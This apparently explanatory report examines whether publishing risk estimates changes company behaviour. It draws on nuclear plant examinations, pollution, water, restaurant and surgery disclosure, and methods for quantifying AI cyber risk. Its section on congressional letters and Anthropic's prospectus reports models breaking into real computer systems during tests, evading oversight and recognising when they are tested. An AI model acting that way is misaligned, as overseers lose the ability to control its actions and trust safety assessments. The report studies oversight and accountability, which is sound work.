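In November 1988 the NRC asked every company licensed to run a reactor to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. The companies used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate core damage frequency and sent in 75 reports covering 108 reactors. The NRC published its findings as NUREG-1560, in draft in November 1996 and about a year later in a final version that included public comments.

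Estimated core damage frequencies varied considerably between plants. Boiling-water reactors, which make steam in the core, had lower frequencies on average than pressurised-water reactors, which keep the water in the core from boiling. Camp, Dingman and colleagues report in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results* that most of the boiling-water reactors fell within a factor of ten of one another, but one plant with two reactors was far below the rest. Among pressurised-water reactors, frequencies often varied more within a type than between types.

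Camp and colleagues, who worked for the NRC and its contractors, attributed the spread in estimates to plant design, modelling assumptions and input data such as the chance of human error, but did not say how much each contributed. The importance of each cause also varied by type of accident. Taylor (1996) told the commissioners in *Status of the IPE and IPEEE Programs* that design and operation generally mattered more than modelling for total loss of power at one large group of boiling-water reactors. For instance, batteries lasted two hours at the Brunswick plant and fourteen at Pilgrim, and plants whose batteries lasted more than four hours had much lower estimates.

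Some modelling choices nevertheless had large effects on the estimates. The analysts for the Susquehanna plant left out shared causes of failure, which made the plant's diesel generators look more reliable. At Hope Creek, the company found that a ventilation failure in an electrical room could eventually cut off both power and cooling, so it wrote a procedure for cooling the room by other means. Including this procedure in the analysis lowered the estimated core damage frequency a hundredfold, according to NRC's *Individual Plant Examination Program*. The procedure did make the plant safer, but the size of the estimated reduction depended on how reliably the analysts assumed staff would carry it out in an emergency.

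Uncertainty within each estimate also made the plants harder to rank. In a detailed study of five plants in 1990, the NRC found that the 95th percentile for a single plant was ten to a hundred times the 5th, and that the plants' ranges overlapped considerably. A tenfold difference between two plants' estimates could therefore fall within the uncertainty of either one.

The NRC had asked companies to report any "vulnerability" without defining the word. About a fifth of the plants used thresholds from an industry group, a quarter used the NRC's own objectives, and another quarter looked for anything that contributed an unusually large share of the total. The NRC could find no explicit definition for the remaining 30%. Browns Ferry, Sequoyah and Watts Bar used a core damage frequency threshold of 5 in 10,000, five times the NRC's objective. Vermont Yankee used the objective itself, so a result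 of 2 in 10,000 would have prompted a search for vulnerabilities there but not at the other three. Only about 20% of plants explicitly reported a vulnerability, but because definitions differed, readers could not conclude that the other 80% were safer.

The searches were more productive than the labels suggest, since companies identified over 500 possible improvements. At Calvert Cliffs, staff had to take two backup cooling pumps out of service whenever one steam valve needed maintenance, so the company added valves that let one pump stay available. Kewaunee's engineers realised that a flood in the turbine building could force open doors leading to safety equipment, and changed the direction the doors swung. At Millstone 3, an earthquake could have disabled the diesel generators by breaking the bolts that anchored their oil coolers, and the company replaced the bolts. FitzPatrick's analysts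 found that an earlier modification had made three of the four loops that remove heat after a shutdown dependent on either one of two electrical connections.

The NRC's reviewers checked whether each company's method could have found weaknesses and whether the results were reasonable. By March 1996 they had been unable to confirm this for three plants, Dresden, Quad Cities and Zion. Most results could not be compared directly with the NRC's 1986 health goals, because the NRC had not asked companies to estimate deaths outside the plant. Its staff had to use earlier studies to make the comparison.

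In a 2000 report, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that nuclear risk calculations had no minimum standards. The calculations assumed that workers made far fewer mistakes than the record showed and that reactor pressure vessels could not fail, although brittle metal had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to close. The industry later adopted a common standard for such assessments, with peer review.

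### Colour-coded findings

In 2000 the NRC brought risk estimates into routine inspection. It acknowledged that its previous oversight had not always focused on the most important safety issues and had at times been "overly subjective". Under the new reactor oversight process, the NRC colour-codes many inspection findings by how much the failing raised the plant's core damage frequency.

| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per reactor-year | Usual response to a single finding |
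|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million | The company fixes the problem under normal inspection |
| White | 1 to 10 in a million | An extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| Yellow | 10 to 100 in a million | A broader extra inspection, with more senior NRC attention |
| Red | More than 100 in a million | An extensive inspection of the plant and how it is run |

Suppose inspectors discover that one of the two diesel generators in the earlier example could not have started at any time in the past thirty days. With only one generator, the core damage frequency is 0.05 × 0.021 × 0.1, or 105 in a million per year, instead of 7. The plant spent thirty days in that condition, so the increase is 98 × 30/365, or about 8 in a million, which makes the finding white. If the fault had lasted sixty days, the finding would be yellow.

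An analyst who forgot the shared cause would have started from 2 in a million instead of 7, but would have found the same increase. This helps explain why Lewis and colleagues trusted the method more for comparisons than for totals. Some other errors do change the increase. If engineers actually fail to restore power 20% of the time instead of 10%, the increase doubles and the thirty-day finding would be rated yellow.

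The NRC publishes the colours, most of the inspection reports behind them and each plant's place in an "action matrix", the table that links colours to responses. Several lesser findings together can move a plant to a stricter level. Because the matrix sets out the response in advance, an outsider who sees a white finding can check whether the extra inspection took place. Companies can contest a colour before it becomes final, and have good reason to, since a small change in an assumption may save them a long inspection. The NRC uses other methods to assign colours to findings on matters such as emergency planning and security, because core damage frequency doesn't capture them.

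### Less public detail after September 2001

A list of the ways a reactor can lose its cooling can help a saboteur as well as an engineer. On 11 October 2001, a month after the attacks on New York and Washington, the NRC took its whole website offline, restoring it in stages as staff reviewed the contents. In August 2004 it stopped publishing security findings, but it resumed releasing some information about them in 2006. In October 2004 it closed its online document library for another review, and its staff drew up criteria for withholding unclassified reactor information that could help an attacker.

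The NRC also withholds its own computer models of the plants from the public. A resident can learn that a finding was rated white and read what went wrong, but cannot rerun the model to check whether the rating should have been yellow. Before 2001, outsiders had more of the plant-specific detail needed to question such a result.

The restrictions were uneven. The NUREG-1560 draft, which names weak points at individual plants, is still on the NRC's website. The NRC also produced a public overview report on each major part of its recent study of all the main risks at a single site. The public figures did not cover sabotage, which was later the reason for withholding the detail, because it had never been part of the 1986 goals or the plant examinations.

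### Which effects are documented

The best-documented effect is that analysts found weaknesses and companies fixed them. Hardware changes made up about half of the improvements proposed for boiling-water reactors. When companies sent in their reports, they had already made roughly 65% of the proposed hardware changes and about 45% of the proposed changes to procedures. The NRC thought some of this work might not have happened without the examinations, but its separate 1988 rule on loss of power also prompted many of the same changes. In most cases nobody calculated how much safer the plants became.

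These repairs came from doing the analysis, and a company could have made them without publishing it. Publication let operators of similar reactors learn from the results, since many of the weaknesses and repairs applied to their plants too. It also let critics examine the method, as happened with the Lewis review.

Regulators' attention did shift, because the oversight process ties extra inspections to estimated risk. Whether this made plants safer is less certain. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, says it did in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, which describes two decades of improving performance alongside the risk-based approach. But the institute also credits the industry's own standards body, and it has an interest in lighter regulation of low-risk matters. Performance might have improved under the old inspections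 too.

There is much less evidence that the public used the figures to compare plants. The NRC built a database of plant designs and core damage frequencies from the examinations, which made comparison possible. But different teams had made the estimates using different assumptions, so a resident comparing two plants would have needed an engineer's help to tell whether the one with the lower figure was safer or had been modeled more optimistically.

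## Whether published figures change what companies do

Whether publishing AI risk figures influences companies, as advocates expect, depends on who reads the figures and what those readers can do about them. In nuclear power, for example, inspectors return to a plant when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rates a safety failing "white", but usually nothing happens when a resident looks up the same plant's core damage frequency.

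### Transparency and accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or an institution, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

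A company that publishes a risk estimate provides information and perhaps an explanation. Bovens considers openness necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because it doesn't guarantee that anyone in particular will examine the information. The company must also feel obliged to give its account. That obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, so a developer's promise to publish risk reports could count.

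Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. Bovens thinks it does, though the body holding someone to account need not use them. He counts mild consequences, such as bad publicity, as sanctions, along with consequences that someone else imposes. For example, an audit office usually can't punish a wasteful agency, but it can inform a parliament that can.

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports meet much of this definition. But METR can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model, so a review can have consequences beyond embarrassment only if someone with more power acts on it.

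### Factory pollution

The US Toxics Release Inventory is the best-known test of disclosure alone. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law required factories to report each year how much they released of roughly 300 chemicals, but it did not require them to release less.

The economist James Hamilton found in 1995 that publicly traded companies in the US Toxics Release Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the government first released the data. In 1997, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen reported that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases of the chemicals on the inventory's original list fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1999.

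Researchers disagree about how much of that fall was real. Factories had to report a chemical only if they handled more than a threshold amount. Suppose a factory uses 10,100 pounds of a solvent and releases 4,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, below the 10,000-pound threshold, and releases 3,950. It no longer has to report, so its releases appear to fall by 4,000 pounds when they really fell by 50. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this effect could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

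The factories also estimated many of their own figures. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with data from government air monitors and found that large reported drops in lead and nitric acid did not match the measured concentrations. Even the real part of the decline is hard to attribute to disclosure, because Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and no comparable figures exist from before the inventory began.

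### Drinking water

A 1996 law required American water utilities to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and violations of health standards. Utilities that served more than 10,000 people had to mail it to every customer, while smaller ones could use less direct methods. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used this difference in a 2008 study of 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They concluded that the mailing requirement reduced violations at the larger utilities by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

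This is stronger evidence than the pollution inventory, because the smaller utilities show roughly what would have happened without the mailings. Customers could not switch water companies, so the pressure presumably came through complaints, local politics or managers' wish to avoid bad news.

Violations are an imperfect measure of clean water, though. Under the bacteria rule of the time, a utility that found bacteria in two of 39 samples in a month was in violation. One more clean sample would make it two in 40, or exactly 5%, which the rule allowed. Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe found in 2009 that some Massachusetts utilities took extra samples to avoid violations.

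### Restaurant grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose by about 5%. Before the grades, a restaurant's score had made no difference to its revenue, but afterwards an A raised revenue by about 5%. Jin and Leslie also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

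Researchers cited this last result for years as evidence that a simple public grade could protect health. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader collected more data and concluded in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) that the result did not hold up. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades arrived, so illness was bound to fall as the outbreak ended. The same method also showed an "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Ho and colleagues also wrote in an earlier version of the paper that a few outbreaks caused most of the hospital admissions, which made false positives likely over such a short period. The designs that avoided this problem were too weak to detect even a large benefit.

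Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their finding in a reply published alongside the critique. They confirmed a marked decline compared with central and northern California, but found no significant decline compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades may have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. That is possible, but the end of a regional outbreak would produce the same pattern.

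The dispute is about illness and does not challenge the higher scores or the change in revenue. The scores may partly reflect how inspectors behaved. Daniel Ho analyzed over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions for *Fudging the Nudge* and found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

Customers respond to hygiene information when they see it while choosing where to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in San Francisco in which posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive a second.

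### Heart surgery

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after coronary bypass surgery at the end of 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. New York's adjusted rate fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, which made disclosure look very successful.

A surgeon can lower a death rate by operating better or by turning away patients who are likely to die. A hospital that operates on 150 patients with a 1% risk of death and 50 with a 10% risk can expect 6.5 deaths, a rate of 3.25%. If it refuses half of the high-risk patients, the expected rate drops to about 2.3% with no improvement in surgery. Adjusting the rate for how ill patients are should correct this, but surgeons know things about their patients that the adjustment leaves out.

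David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite tested for this in 2003, comparing elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. They looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack as well as patients who had surgery, because surgeons can select only the second group. Surgery patients in the two states were healthier after the report cards appeared, judging by their hospital costs in the year before surgery, which fell by roughly 4% to 5% relative to other states.

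Sicker patients fared worse and their treatment cost more. The report cards helped match the sickest surgery patients with teaching hospitals, but Dranove and his co-authors concluded that they had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

### Why catastrophe estimates are different

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, describes the steps by which disclosure changes behaviour. People must receive the information when they are making a decision, understand it, and choose differently because of it. The company must then notice the change in their choices and find it worthwhile to reduce the risk instead of, say, improving its figures by other means. The book counted Los Angeles's restaurant grades among the clear successes, before the evidence about illness came into doubt.

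The restaurant grades fit this chain well up to the last step, since diners saw the card at the door and owners saw the effect on their revenue. The surgery report cards show how the last step can fail, because hospitals responded partly by changing which patients they operated on.

An estimate of catastrophic AI risk fits the chain poorly from the start. People can count or measure pounds of solvent, water violations and deaths after surgery, and an air monitor may reveal an error in a factory's report within a year. The estimated chance that an AI model will contribute to a catastrophe comes from modeling events that have mostly never happened, and a company can lower that estimate by changing an assumption without changing the actual risk.

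The people at risk also have few ways to respond. A diner who dislikes a restaurant's C grade can eat elsewhere, but cancelling a subscription doesn't protect a customer from a developer that accepts a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk of a pandemic. Most of the people who would suffer have no dealings with the company. Catastrophe estimates therefore depend more than restaurant grades do on institutions that can act on them for the public.

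Some AI figures, such as counts of security incidents, are closer to the older kind. They are less informative about catastrophe, but a determined outsider can ask what they include.

### Congress and the 141,006 test runs

Members of Congress did this in 2026, after Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The three incidents involved six of those runs.

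On 10 August, 22 members of Congress sent Anthropic a letter with 17 questions, many in several parts (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked whether the company believed it had now identified every unauthorised action, and what basis it had for assuring them that no comparable incident remained undiscovered. They gave it two weeks to reply and asked it to publish the logs.

Anthropic replied on the last day. On 2 September, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who had led the first letter, called the answer insufficient. In his follow-up, Casar (2026) wrote that the company had not fully answered most of the questions. He asked what period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones. He also said the company had not addressed how often models it used internally had acted outside their permitted environment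 in the past year. He set a new deadline of 15 September.

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. It said its first search had relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of these for closer review by Claude, which found no other cases as severe.

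Casar was right to ask about coverage. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. The fourth incident brought the total to seven runs, and seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. Anthropic did not present either as an incident rate, but a reader could easily calculate one, and the second looks almost 3,000 times safer than the first even though it includes one more incident. The difference comes entirely from which transcripts are in the total.

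Anthropic says it found the missing transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. That work, not the congressional letters, exposed a gap that the company's own review had missed. In the letters, members of Congress publicly put a question to the company and showed which parts it had left unanswered.

Casar's party was in the minority in the House of Representatives, so he could not call a hearing or issue a subpoena by himself. According to *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), a press release from his office, he and other members asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. The Next Web reported no sign at the time that Johnson had been persuaded. In Bovens's terms, the members could question and judge the companies, but only people who had not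 joined them could impose the most serious consequences.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering on 26 October. American law requires a prospectus to describe the main risks to investors. According to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), these took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, over four times the length of Meta's.

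In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models are getting better at evading oversight. It also discloses the four hacking incidents. In an earlier draft, which Reuters described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), the company acknowledged that models may be aware that they are being tested, and that this significantly limits its ability to assess their safety.

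None of the reports on the prospectus quotes a probability from it for any of these dangers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, mentions chief executive Dario Amodei's personal estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Reuters cites an estimate by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, of a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within a decade. Both are individuals' estimates of the risk from AI in general, not company estimates of the risk from Anthropic's products.

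The law helps explain why the warnings are long but lack numbers. Investors can sue over a prospectus that leaves out or misstates something important, so a company has good reason to list every danger it can think of. It has no duty to say how likely each one is, and a figure that later looked too low could be used against it. An investor can read all 93 pages without learning whether the company puts the chance of a catastrophe next year at 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

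Investors have power over a company that wants their money, as the first pollution reports showed. But securities law directs their attention to losses for shareholders, and Anthropic's prospectus often ends a warning by saying that the event could harm the company's business. Shareholders can lose no more than the price of their shares, while the public's losses from a disaster have no such limit. A shareholder might therefore reasonably accept a small chance of a disaster that would bankrupt the company in exchange for large profits.

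### Courts, insurers and customers

Courts can order a company to produce documents or answer under oath, which Casar could not do. They usually act only after someone has sued, often because harm has already occurred. A published limit would give them something definite to compare with a developer's internal estimates. For the same reason, a company's lawyers may well advise it not to publish one.

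Insurers have the most direct use for a risk estimate, because they need one to set a price. They can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. Insurance may not be available for the largest harms, though. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of the whole industry.

Business customers can switch to another developer, and some have considerable leverage. Ortutay reports that Anthropic gets much of its revenue from a few customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, and that its finances could suffer if even one of them cut back. A customer of that size could demand to see the evidence behind a risk estimate before renewing a contract. It would have much more reason to ask whether the model might damage its own systems than to ask about a pandemic that would harm its competitors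 just as badly.

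## How an AI risk estimate is built, and where two developers diverge

To check a developer's risk estimate, a customer or regulator would first need to know how the developer calculated it. SaferAI has published one of the first procedures for quantifying the kind of factors that Anthropic rated only in words in its August report. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the procedure's six steps. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), applies them to nine kinds of cyberattack.

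### Scenarios, steps and a baseline without AI

The analysts begin by choosing scenarios, each defined by an attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks this gives about 560 combinations, too many to model. They keep those that are realistic, have been common in the past and where they expect AI to make a difference. For example, they exclude amateurs attacking a well-guarded defence site, because amateurs rarely try this.

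They then build a risk model for each scenario. For deliberate misuse it has four factors:

Expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose 200 criminal groups practise one kind of extortion. Each makes an attempt every two years on average, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $50 million of damage. That makes 100 attempts and two successes a year, so the expected damage is $100 million a year.

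The analysts usually estimate the chance of success by dividing the attack into steps, much as nuclear engineers do with an accident. SaferAI took its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving through it and stealing data. An attack succeeds only if every tactic in the scenario works, so the analysts estimate the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded, then multiply the results. Small increases at each step therefore compound. If the extortion takes four steps and AI raises the chance of each from 38% to 42%, the overall chance of success rises from about 2% to about 3%.

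Dividing the attack into smaller steps helps analysts see which step AI makes easier, but it can also make the estimate worse. An expert judging whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on the record of such break-ins, whatever methods the hackers used. If the analysts ask about particular methods instead, they leave out every method they haven't thought of.

The third step is to set a baseline, which gives each factor the value it would have if attackers made little or no use of AI. SaferAI drew on crime statistics, security companies' reports and case studies, and had a specialist review each baseline. To test this review, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can catch a planted error, but review doesn't make up for missing data. Attackers seldom publicise their failures,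 many victims don't disclose attacks, and different sources often give very different values for the same statistic.

### From test scores to damage

To link these risk models to a particular AI system, analysts need indicators of what it can do. SaferAI used two sets of tests, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither set tests how well an AI system can deceive people, although several of the scenarios depend on deception, so the experts had to infer that ability from hacking scores.

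The next step is expert elicitation, in which experts imagine an AI system that can solve test problems up to a certain difficulty and estimate what each factor would be if attackers had full use of it. For each factor, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They then discuss their reasons with one another and estimate again.

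SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 estimates for a single scenario, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Because of this workload, the nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used five simulated experts, instances of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with invented professional backgrounds. A human specialist checked their estimates for implausible values.

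In the extortion example, suppose the experts conclude that a new AI model would increase the number of groups to 260, the attempts per group to 0.6 a year and the success rate to 3%, but leave the damage per success at $50 million. There would then be 156 attempts and an average of 4.68 successes a year, with expected annual damage of $234 million.

Each of these best guesses has a range around it, so the last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each factor at random, favouring the values that the expert thinks likelier, and multiplies them. One run might combine 310 groups, 0.5 attempts, a 4% success rate and $40 million per success, giving $248 million. The next might combine 220 groups, 0.7 attempts, 2% and $60 million, giving about $185 million. After thousands of runs, the analysts can read off the average, the middle value and the share of runs in which damage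 exceeded, say, $500 million. Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, would instead give a very wide range with improbable ends, since the factors are unlikely to reach their extremes at the same time.

SaferAI takes all the values in a given run from the same expert. An expert who is pessimistic about everything therefore produces some runs with very bad outcomes. These would be rarer if a run combined one expert's estimate of the number of attackers with another's estimate of the damage.

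The results show how unsure the experts are about average yearly damage, not how much damage varies from year to year. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues accept that this probably understates the risk where a few enormous losses make up much of the total, and they recommend modelling such losses separately.

### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues compared each baseline with two levels of AI ability. The lower level matched the best systems of October 2025, which solved about 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. At that level, estimated damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in phishing by amateurs. The higher level was an AI system that could reliably solve every task in both sets, and estimated damage was higher still. AI has advanced considerably since the study, so the higher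 level may now be more relevant.

AI increased the risk mainly by bringing in more attackers in some scenarios, and in others mainly by improving attackers' chances of success or raising the damage from each successful attack.

At the lower level, estimated damage fell below the baseline for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time might mislead attackers or slow them down. But the estimates also fell partly because some baseline ranges included a small chance of very high values, which raises an average, while the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges. The average could therefore drop even when they expected AI to make almost no difference.

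The ransomware scenario for small companies is the only one in which people and simulated experts can be compared. The nine people differed much more over quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than over probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI system became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

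The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. As a result, people's estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times larger than the simulated experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated experts may systematically underestimate total risk. If so, the totals for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

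Other simplifications push the estimates up. SaferAI assumed that attackers could get past any safeguards on the AI system, and it did not model how defenders would respond. Readers therefore can't tell whether the totals are too high or too low.

The report warns against basing decisions on the exact numbers and recommends using them only for relative comparisons, such as judging which defences to strengthen first. In 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made a similar distinction about its reactor study.

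### Networks and bands

SaferAI's risk models are simple Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows connect uncertain quantities that influence one another. When new evidence changes the probability of one quantity, the network updates the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to estimate how likely it is that AI has crossed a threshold for intolerable cyber risk.

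Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that an AI model can write phishing messages as well as an expert. They put the chance of crossing the threshold at 30% if it can and 5% if it can't, which makes 10% overall. The model then gets a test result that is three times as likely for an expert-level writer as for a weaker one. This raises the chance that it writes at expert level to 43% and the chance of crossing the threshold to about 16%.

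Jackson and colleagues use phishing to illustrate where the inputs might come from. In one experiment they cite, 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages from an automated system that had researched them, about the same share as for messages written by human experts, and far more than the 12% for ordinary phishing. The network could also use crime statistics, tests of AI models and the strength of email filters, so it could account for the defenders that SaferAI left out. Jackson and colleagues do not propose a definitive threshold.

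Large networks are hard to fill in, however. If a quantity has five inputs and each input can be in four states, the analysts need probabilities for 1,024 combinations. In their later survey of open problems, Jackson and colleagues add that a standard network can't directly represent loops, such as attackers and defences adapting to each other.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) puts breadth before detail. Its framework takes assessors through an AI system's abilities, specialist knowledge and means of acting on the world, and the areas of life in which it might do harm. Most current assessments cover only a few familiar dangers, and Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

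Because the data are so poor, assessors using this framework place likelihood and severity in broad bands, and the results go into a report card of risk levels. Bands avoid false precision but hide real differences. If one band ran from $10 million to $100 million and the next from $100 million to $1 billion, an estimate of $99 million would fall in the same band as $11 million but a different band from $101 million.

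Three competent teams could therefore study the same crime, and one could publish a dollar figure, another a probability of crossing a threshold, and the third a risk level. The results would also measure different things, since SaferAI calculates marginal risk and Wisakanto and colleagues aim for absolute risk.

### One AI model, two figures

Developers can also get very different results with the same method. Suppose Developer A and Developer B both assess the AI model in the extortion example. They agree that yearly damage would be $100 million without AI and $234 million if criminals had full use of the model.

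Developer A subtracts the damage that would happen without AI, which leaves $134 million. It believes its safeguards would prevent half of that, so it reports $67 million.

Developer B points out that criminals can already use rival models, and would do $210 million of damage with them. It subtracts that amount instead, which leaves $24 million. It believes its safeguards would prevent 90% of the remaining damage, so it reports $2.4 million.

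A's figure is about 28 times B's, although both describe the same AI model and the same crime. The difference in baseline accounts for a factor of 5.6 and the difference in safeguards for a factor of 5.

| Share of added damage that safeguards prevent | Compared with no AI | Compared with rival models |
|---|---|---|
| None | $134 million | $24 million |
| Half | $67 million (Developer A) | $12 million |
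| 90% | $13.4 million | $2.4 million (Developer B) |

SaferAI, which uses a no-AI baseline and gives no credit for safeguards, would report $134 million.

Both baselines are legitimate, but they are useful for different decisions. A's shows how much worse AI has made this crime, which matters to a government setting limits for the whole industry. B's shows how much difference it would make to withhold this one model while others stayed available, which matters to a board deciding whether to release it.

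B's baseline can hide harm that developers cause together. If two developers had identical models, each could include the other's model in its baseline and report that its own added no damage, even though AI had raised the yearly damage by $134 million. Jackson and colleagues found that in 2025 most developers' safety frameworks compared new models with existing AI, as B does.

B's baseline also depends on its rivals' safeguards, which B may know little about. Suppose rivals' safeguards prevented 90% of the $110 million that rival models would otherwise add, and B's own safeguards prevented only half of the $134 million. Yearly damage would be $111 million without B's model and $167 million with it. B's model would then add $56 million, compared with $12 million in the table, which leaves out rivals' safeguards.

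A's baseline gets harder to establish over time. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks carried out without AI to become scarce as criminals use AI in less obvious ways. Analysts may eventually have to run experiments in which some volunteers have AI help and others don't. Until then, they have to rely on old crime figures, even though criminals' methods change quickly.

A's figure may also overstate how much its safeguards help the public. If rival models had no effective safeguards, criminals A turned away would use those models instead, and total damage would stay at $210 million or more.

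### Facts and conventions

Six choices explain many of the gaps between estimates like these. How much the safeguards prevent is mainly a question of fact. The scenarios, the baseline, the period and the use of a mean or a median are mainly conventions, though applying each one requires facts. The allowance for unknown pathways (routes to harm that the analysts have not modelled) is partly fact and partly convention.

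| Choice | What evidence could settle | What people have to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios covered | How common and how damaging each kind of attack is | Which kinds the total must include |
| Baseline | How much damage there would be without AI, or with only rival models | Which of these to subtract |
| Period | How the damage changes over time | Which months or years to count |
| Credit for safeguards | How much misuse they prevent | How much proof a developer needs before claiming credit |
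| Unknown pathways | How often past attackers used routes that analysts had missed | How much to add for routes nobody has thought of |
| Mean or median | How the simulated results are spread out | Which of the two to publish |

If A and B had the same AI model and safeguards, their claims of 50% and 90% could not both be right. Testers could narrow the gap by trying to misuse the model. But whether to subtract the damage done without AI or the damage done with rival models depends on what the figure is for, so testing could not settle it.

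Developers that model more scenarios can look worse for being thorough. A developer that models nine kinds of cybercrime will usually report a higher total risk than one that models three, even if their AI models are equally dangerous. Jackson and colleagues note that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only part of the risk. A lower bound can show that a developer has exceeded its numeric risk tolerance, but not that the developer is within it.

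The measurement period affects the figure even when it is expressed as a yearly rate. One developer could measure the damage in the first three months after a release, before most criminals had learned to use the new model, and multiply it by four. Another could measure the damage over the whole second year.

Murray and colleagues set the allowance for unknown pathways at zero to keep their calculations simple, while acknowledging that they had not included every pathway. Suppose the analysts in the extortion example add one percentage point to the chance of success for pathways they have missed. If they add it only to the case with AI, on the grounds that AI may invent new pathways, the added damage rises from $134 million to $212 million. If they also add it to the baseline, the added damage is $162 million.

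The mean and the median can differ widely when a few simulation runs produce very high damage. Suppose that nine in ten runs put the added damage at $20 million and the tenth puts it at $1.16 billion. The median is $20 million and the mean is $134 million, so a developer could cut its published figure by 85% by switching from the mean to the median, without changing any assumptions about attackers. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the human experts' estimates were so uneven that the mean was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results.

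## How AI developers are compared today

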